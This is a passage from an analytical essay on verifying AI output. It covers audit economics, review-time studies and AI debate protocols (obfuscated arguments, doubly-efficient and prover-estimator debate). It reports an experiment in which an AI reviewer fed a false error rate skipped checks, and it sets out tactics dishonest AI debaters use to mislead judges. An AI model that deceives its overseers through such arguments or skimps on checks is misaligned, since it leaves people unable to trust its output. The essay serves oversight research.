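Lijo sees a possible example in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants an ordinary-looking task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred people, so they saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or seen little at stake in an experiment, and the published results fit either explanation.

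### An AI reviewer with false information

Lijo used an AI reviewer to separate the effect of a false belief from that of low stakes, because an experimenter can set what information the reviewer has and how much time it loses by checking or by missing an error. The drafts were short financial briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' financial statements one at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would lose 600, so a complete check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

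When the reviewer received the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the search model predicts a gradual increase. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always checked every line. Partial checking would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in another part of the experiment.

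In the main test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it checked the same drafts and let no wrong figures through. The false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to about 135 minutes of lost time later, based on the time values in the instructions.

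Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Errors still escaped in 17.5% of the briefs.

In all 16 escapes in these two conditions, the reviewer had never looked up a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it did look at such a line, it corrected the figure. Its failures therefore came from checking too little, although these figures were very easy to judge because each either matched a statement or didn't. The experiment tested one model on one task, with planted errors and costs written into the model's instructions, and gives no direct evidence about people. But it suggests that whoever supplies the error rate can control how much such a reviewer checks, which is a problem if that rate comes from the developer of the system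 under review.

### How many clean audits before checking can stop

An overseer can also measure the error rate by auditing drafts thoroughly and counting the failures. To stop checking safely, the overseer needs good evidence that the rate is below break-even, which is 0.85% here. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of n drafts in a row having no errors would be (1 − 0.0085)^n, which is below 5% when n is 352. So 352 audits in a row without an error justify stopping, with 95% confidence. The number of audits needed is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate.

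Even a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time, comfortably below break-even, has only about a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. The figure of 352 also assumes that audits catch every error. If they catch 92%, as a 12-minute check does in the first example, the overseer needs about 385 audits. The result applies only to the type of task audited, and arguably only to the version of the model audited.

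An overseer needs more clean audits before stopping when an escaped error would do more harm. If an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the break-even rate falls to about 0.008%, and stopping requires about 36,000 clean audits. For work where one error could do severe damage, an overseer is unlikely ever to collect enough evidence this way to justify stopping.

Where errors cost less to deal with, auditing can show that checking isn't worthwhile. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that wrote Lijo's financial briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. At a break-even error rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that checking wasn't worthwhile. In a separate comparison, Sonnet checked every line of 20 Haiku drafts and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

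### When someone else pays for the error

The cost c includes everything that follows from an escaped error, whoever bears it. A firm deciding how much to check may count only its own share. Suppose it bears 60 of the 600 minutes and its customers bear the rest. Its break-even rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 10% of its drafts are wrong, the firm saves no time by checking them, so they all go out unchecked.

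This incentive is central to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical model of an economy in which AI agents do much of the work. Every task in the model has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output is right, which may be milliseconds for a syntax error and years for an investment. The search model has no equivalent, because in it the evidence already exists. More experienced experts check faster but also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half the time but earns two and a half times as much, verification costs 25% more.

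Firms automate a task when machines can do it for less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify the output only if a check costs less than the most they are willing to pay for one. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone, where competition pushes firms to use AI output without checking it. As computing power grows, machines can eventually do every task, but people can still verify only some of them. Verification becomes the scarce input, and growth in unverified output adds hidden costs rather than value.

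The number of people able to check AI output may even shrink. Experts learn partly by doing junior work, which is often the easiest to automate. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fall is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

They conclude that reviewers will have to ration their attention and check samples, and that laws making firms liable for harm would lead them to check more. They also warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that firms which skip verification are building up "technical debt" that will eventually fall due.

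The theory makes the incentives clear, but its conclusion that verification will be scarce follows largely from how it defines the two costs. Computing power lowers the cost of automation directly, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. If tools shortened feedback times as quickly as computing power made automation cheaper, the gap between the two costs would not have to widen. Catalini and colleagues allow for such tools and recommend investing in them, but they don't estimate how fast either cost is changing.

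### How long people spend reviewing AI work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, and asked experienced professionals to compare AI deliverables with human ones. On the 220 tasks they studied in most detail, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, while GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes to produce one. A single copy of the model working without a break would therefore keep about 24 reviewers busy.

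Going by production time alone, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals. The researchers then calculated what happens if a professional reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task from scratch whenever the attempt isn't good enough. Judges preferred GPT-5's deliverable to the human one 39% of the time, so the speedup is

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

Trying the model repeatedly before giving up raises this to 1.39. With the weaker GPT-4o, trying once and reviewing the result took longer than doing the work by hand.

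These figures come from October 2025 and newer models would win more often, but review time limits the benefit however good the model is. Lijo points out that even if the professional accepted every GPT-5 deliverable, the speedup would be only 404/113.5, or about 3.6. To go faster, the professional has to review more quickly or leave some work unreviewed. Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviewers would probably get quicker with practice, since the 109-minute figure comes from each grader's first look at a task.

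The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, but two experts comparing the same deliverables agreed only 71% of the time, partly because some criteria, such as style, are subjective. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have been catastrophic in real use.

Software developers spent a much smaller share of their time reviewing AI code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge their own time this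 badly are unlikely to know how much of it they spend checking.

Screen recordings of 44 of the AI tasks give a better measure. The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, including roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI code. Even so, they later spent an average of 15 minutes fixing problems other people raised about their AI-assisted work, compared with 9 minutes for work done without AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

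The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation behind the study, repeated it with tools from late 2025. Developers who had taken part before spent 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits spent 4% less, though neither result is clearly different from zero. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Review time has also become harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken them.

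## When checking is easier than making, and when a flaw cannot be located

The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study could review a piece of work much faster than they could have done it themselves, but reviewing it took them much longer than GPT-5 had taken to produce it. When AI researchers say that checking is easier than making, they usually mean that people can check work more easily than they can do it themselves. This is often true, and some prominent plans for overseeing AI depend on it. But it fails for some kinds of claim, and in the worst case everyone knows that an argument contains a mistake but nobody can find it.

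### The case for easy checking

A sudoku with 30 digits filled in has 51 blank cells and about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them. Solvers can rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but that still takes work. To check a finished grid, a reader only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a sorting program is faulty with one list that comes out in the wrong order, and anyone can run that test, however long it took to find.

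NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a sudoku on a grid of any size has a solution is one such question, because the completed grid is the proof. The class P, which lies inside NP, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P is not all of NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, describes the issue as whether trying exponentially many possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do.

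Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it in many fields. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. This was one of five reasons Leike gave for optimism about a plan in which AI systems would do most of the research on making AI behave as people intend, and people would judge the results. Research on debate between AI systems also starts from this principle, including *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras.

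One of Leike's examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. In an experiment there, reviewing committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they missed the same error, and presumably few of the researchers submitting papers were trying to deceive them.

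Some tasks take as long to check as to do, or much longer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that inventing a diet takes seconds but testing whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths problem. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI systems should improve fastest at the tasks people can check most easily, and their success at those tasks is weak evidence of how well they do tasks that are harder to check.

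### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

The argument from NP is partly circular, as Wentworth pointed out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Wentworth's counterexample is about whether programs eventually stop. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and exits, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

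One commenter replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a programmer delivers one the customer can't understand, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops running. Similarly, many websites let users format their posts only with a language simpler than HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless.

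Sending work back is less useful against someone who wants to deceive the customer, because a program can look obviously safe and still contain a trap. The commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for a missed error were death. Another replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

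The more optimistic commenter also cited a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour, in which laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Leike makes the same point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that if a second AI system points out possible bugs, a person only has to confirm them. But confirming those bugs doesn't show that there are no others, so after fixing them the person still has to decide whether to trust the second system when it reports none.

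Wentworth considers this question central to a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable in general.

Leike accepts that deliberate deception or a lack of evidence can make checking much harder. If people fear that an AI-written program might escape its test environment, they have to judge it by reading alone. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress during 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear standard of success. Leike still expects people to be able to read and understand the work of an AI that does research at human level.

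*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) illustrates how much a checker's evidence matters, using very small programs made up of operations such as doubling and squaring. One checker ran each program on eight inputs, while another judged it only by its length and the operations it contained. Each picked what it judged to be the best of 2,048 candidates. The first checker's picks gave the right output for 83% of inputs on average, compared with 10% for the second's and 8% for a program picked at random. The second checker did better with 512 candidates, probably because a larger pool contains more bad programs that happen to look good. In a bigger version of the experiment, its picks stopped improving as the pool grew but didn't get worse.

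### One counterexample, if anyone can find it

Accepting a claim can take much more or much less work than refuting it, depending on whether the claim is about one case or all cases.

| Claim | What shows that it is true | What shows that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| This sudoku has a solution | One completed grid | An argument that rules out every grid |
| This program handles every input correctly | An argument that covers every input | One input that it handles wrongly |

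A single counterexample refutes a general claim and is often quick to check, which is why others could verify Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within a day. Finding a counterexample can take much longer. Suppose a program takes two 32-bit numbers and has a backdoor that opens for exactly one pair. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, so a computer testing a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. Anyone who knows the pair can demonstrate the backdoor immediately.

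A reviewer who reads the code may spot the backdoor without testing anything, so the long search is necessary only if there is no such shortcut. But many of the claims overseers most need to check are of this kind, for example that a program has no security holes or that a plan has no harmful side effects.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, partly for this reason. In the paper's analogy with complexity theory, a person who judges answers directly can handle only questions in NP, while a debate between perfect players could settle a much larger class. Real debaters, unlike perfect players, may not know where their opponent's mistake is.

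### A false range that nobody can find

In an obfuscated argument, the participants know there is a flaw, but none of them can feasibly locate it. A simple example is factoring, which means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to make a given number.

Suppose someone claims that 91 is prime, so that only 1 and 91 divide it. If 91 had any other divisors, at least one would be smaller than 10, because 10 × 10 is already more than 91. The claim therefore comes down to "91 has no divisor from 2 to 9", which splits into two parts:

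- 91 has no divisor from 2 to 5.
- 91 has no divisor from 6 to 9.

The second part is false, because 7 × 13 = 91. A sceptic can discover this with at most eight divisions.

The sceptic can also show that 91 is not prime without finding the 7. By a theorem of Fermat's, if p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The calculation doesn't show which of the two ranges contains such a factor. The test sometimes misses composite numbers (with 3 in place of 2, the remainder for 91 is 1), so real programs use stricter versions and try several starting numbers.

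The sceptic can try every possible divisor of 91, but not of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. A computer can show that RSA-2048 is composite in well under a second, because repeated squaring reaches the enormous power in about 2,000 steps. Someone could still argue that it is prime by choosing a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The sceptic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which.

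Suppose a sceptic could always pick out a range that was falsely claimed to contain no factor of RSA-2048. They could halve that range, pick out a half for which the claim is false, and repeat. After about 1,000 halvings, one number would be left, and it would be a factor. Reliably locating the false claim is therefore about as hard as factoring RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) gave this example in *Debate update* but did not expect it to fool a judge in practice. The sceptic could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but factoring it is hard. The sceptic therefore has an excuse for not finding the false range, but the opponent has no excuse for not finding a mistake in the test. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments in which the judge can't see such a difference.

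They also showed how to build an obfuscated argument in pure logic. Suppose S is false, and pick an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false. A slightly simplified version of their construction supports S with two claims:

- If A is true, then S is true.
- If the first claim is true, then S is true.

Together, these claims imply S, so at least one must be false. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, so if A is false, the first claim is true and the second is false. If A is true, the first claim is false and the second is true. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim is wrong.

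The arguer can then split each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After 20 rounds, a single false claim has become 1,048,576 claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one.

### Debates about physics

Researchers found the problem in experiments with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI was looking in late 2019 for ways to get correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics question and the other for a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The questions were about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

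The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. The researchers therefore admitted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition ensured the debates were still difficult for the judges.

The dishonest debaters had many ways of misleading even careful judges, and the researchers changed the rules to counter them.

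| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that the researchers introduced |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and change the subject | Each debater lists specific claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Make true claims that are misleading together | The debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement |
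| Keep returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs some of the debater's score |
| Overstate a probability slightly | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are, not just on who was closer |

The last rule was necessary because a debater who exaggerates slightly usually wins. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, they look more accurate 98% of the time.

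None of these rules prevented obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater could use them to expose a mistake only after locating it. A dishonest debater defending a wrong answer could start with a related claim that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true, then support it with further claims of the same kind. After enough steps, the debater would have either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

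Experts could know the right answer and still be unable to find the error in an argument for a wrong one. An experienced physicist often recognises how to approach a problem without reasoning through every step, but that skill may be little help with an argument that divides the problem in an unnatural way. The physicist may also struggle to convince a layperson that the division is suspicious.

Honest arguments could look much like obfuscated ones to the judge. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument will be right, but so will nearly every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had around 30 questions with less than half of the argument filled in. In the final questions, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest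 debater.

A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could quote unsupported statements from the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a long argument deserves trust only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or if it would still hold despite a few flaws. The next section describes later debate protocols meant to improve on this.

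The evidence from these experiments consists of worked examples. According to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often those arguments would beat an honest opponent.

### How secure the hardness assumptions are

The factoring example depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Much of what computer scientists say about hard problems depends on unproven assumptions, and an important one failed in October 2026.

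The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released a proof that this is false, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A simpler refutation, the subject of Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), existed by late November.

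The number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm still grows very fast, but its exponent, roughly n × log log n / √(log n), grows more slowly than n. Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that results that relied on the hypothesis to show other problems are hard have lost their support, although they may still be true. The algorithm doesn't help with every problem in NP, and whether P equals NP remains open.

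The refutation has no practical effect on 3-SAT so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But specialists had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years, so an oversight method that depends on a similar assumption could suddenly lose its guarantee.

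Factoring has become somewhat easier in practice. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, in September 2026. This was an engineering achievement using a known method. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar progress on older encryption keys half as long as RSA-2048. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, but nobody has built one.

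In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. Aaronson had written that AI companies held important unpublished results in cryptography, but he rejected the factoring claim, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

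A fast factoring method would let a sceptic find the false range in the argument about RSA-2048, but it would help little with the arguments about icebergs and trains. Even if P equalled NP, finding the flaw quickly would require a program that can check each step, and in those arguments a person has to judge the steps. Suppose an argument has a million steps, exactly one is false, and a person needs a minute to judge each. With no clue to where the flaw is, the person would need over 8,000 hours on average to find it. A debater who could predict the person's judgements could search much faster, but the predictions would have to be accurate even for steps written to look right.

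## Debate between AI systems

In a debate, a second AI system looks for a flaw in the first system's claim, and a person judges only the final point on which the two disagree. This saves the person most of the work of refuting a false claim, but the second system still has to find the flaw. Researchers have changed the rules of debate several times to keep that search feasible, and they have tested how well people and weaker AI models judge the debates.

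### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* describes a debate in which two AI systems each answer the same question. They choose their own answers, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train the systems on these verdicts, and a trained system can then answer questions without a debate each time.

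*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. One system writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, in which the function calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can decide the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

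The person has then settled one narrow dispute. If the reviewer missed a worse bug, the person never hears about it. The verdict is evidence about the whole pull request only if the reviewer was good enough to pick the strongest objection.

An example from mathematics shows how debate can save the judge work but demand a lot of the opponent. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Suppose a system claims there are 78,500. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the system splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. But the opponent has to identify a wrong count in every round, which no computer could do for much larger ranges.

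### What the proposal assumes

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This can be reconciled with Brandolini's law because the law is about how little effort it takes to make a false statement, while a liar in a debate must also defend the statement against an opponent's questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei illustrate this with a game in which two people describe a photograph that the judge can't see. One says truthfully that it shows a cat and points out its green eye. The other says it shows a dog, and that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest player can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and when the researchers played the game informally, they found lying extremely difficult.

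Researchers have to test whether the same holds for harder questions. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, an AI model argued for conspiracy theories about as persuasively as against them, but it had no opponent during the conversation.

The debaters also need to be about equally able, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Developers can arrange this by having two copies of the same model debate. But equal ability is not enough if neither copy can find the flaw, as in the factoring example. The 2018 theory avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

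### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, one debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge reads which step that is and checks it. If the computation consists of s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

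log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. The result counts only the judge's reading, because it again assumes all-powerful debaters.

Doubly-efficient debate, published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2024, also limits how much computation the honest debater needs. If a system needs T steps to solve a problem, the honest side can win the debate with roughly T × log T steps. For a problem that takes a million steps, this is about 20 million, give or take a constant factor. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the problem is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method assumes both debaters can predict how a person would judge any step, but a real person judges the disputed one.

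The honest side can do this because a debater must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. A dishonest debater can no longer split a claim into huge, vague parts and leave the opponent to search them. For example, a debater who claimed that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out the check of every possible factor, which nobody could do.

The motivating example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was, but the AI system would have to be able to justify every passage. In the pull-request example, the author would have to document how and why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. This moves work from people to computers, which is usually worthwhile. It doesn't help when a system has reached a correct answer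 but can't write out a full argument for it.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, doesn't require the full argument. It also no longer requires the opponent to say where the flaw is. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

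1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply that its earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses points.
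4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
5. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it.

The prover's score in the last step is

direction × (verdict − probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimator's probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The verdict is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not.

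In the factoring example, the prover splits the claim that a number is prime into four smaller claims, one for each range of possible factors. Exactly one of the four is false, and neither system knows which. Under the 2018 rules, the opponent has to pick the false one. If the prover does this for five rounds, the opponent has less than one chance in a thousand of picking the false claim every time.

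The estimator can instead say that the original claim is certainly false, and give each of the four smaller claims a 75% chance of being true. To keep the example short, suppose a person could judge one of those claims directly. If the prover picks one and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 points when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average it gains

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

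Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The prover could score above zero on average only if it had information about where the factor was. It gets points at the start for an answer that agrees with the estimator's first probability, so it would have done better to answer that the number is not prime. A flaw that neither side can find therefore counts against the prover, whereas under the 2018 rules the prover would usually have won.

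A code reviewer could work in a similar way. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests of them. If the author can't supply convincing tests, the reviewer can give the code a low probability of being correct without having found a bug.

### What the theorem guarantees

A useful debate protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a right answer can win. Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. In prover-estimator debate, both depend on the number of rounds, d, and on a number ρ (rho) that measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in its parts. For nearly all questions, an honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims, and whose argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, gets an average score of at least

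1 / ρ^(d + 1)

whatever the estimator does. Against a good enough estimator, no prover can get an average score above

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d + 1) + η

where η (eta) is a small error. If η is small enough, a prover can match the honest score only by answering nearly every question correctly.

An honest prover wins because a dishonest estimator eventually has to contradict either itself or the person who judges the last claim. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the prover then gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

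The theorem limits how much more computing power the estimator needs than the prover. This limit grows with the square of 1/η, and by a factor of 2^(3q) if the prover splits each claim into q parts. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each claim is split into few parts.

The theorem also doesn't give developers a way to build the estimator. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one.

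### True arguments that fail

The condition on ρ is called stability. A split is stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors are linked.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

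A proof with 20 steps, all of them necessary, is much more sensitive, with a ρ of 20. Even if the proof is correct, the estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong, equally likely to be any of them, so the conclusion is certainly false. It then gives each step a 95% chance of being right. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only five percentage points off on each step, so the prover gains little by challenging any one step.

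An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument in which one of the 20 steps was wrong. Since the protocol can't tell the two cases apart, it rejects both. Developers could allow a higher ρ, but this would shrink the scores and require more debates to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one. An honest prover can also look for a more stable argument for the same conclusion. If it can't find one, the protocol rejects a true claim. The protection against false approvals does not depend on stability.

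The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is wrong given the answers to other parts. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that a part is wrong when nothing is known about the others. The difference matters in the 20-step proof, where the estimator gives each step only a 5% chance of being wrong, but if 19 steps are right, the last is certainly wrong. The prover can challenge only one step's marginal probability, so the definition has to cover linked errors like these. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the proof and became co-authors.

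### Picking a part at random

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. The opponent now calculates whether the prover's split is too sensitive, instead of estimating probabilities. If the split is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

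Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the prover lists as supporting it don't, so an opponent who knows nothing about the papers has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false entry at random. If the prover says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry could change the result, and the opponent's chance of picking it might be only one in 50. The protocol doesn't allow an argument that sensitive to a single error.

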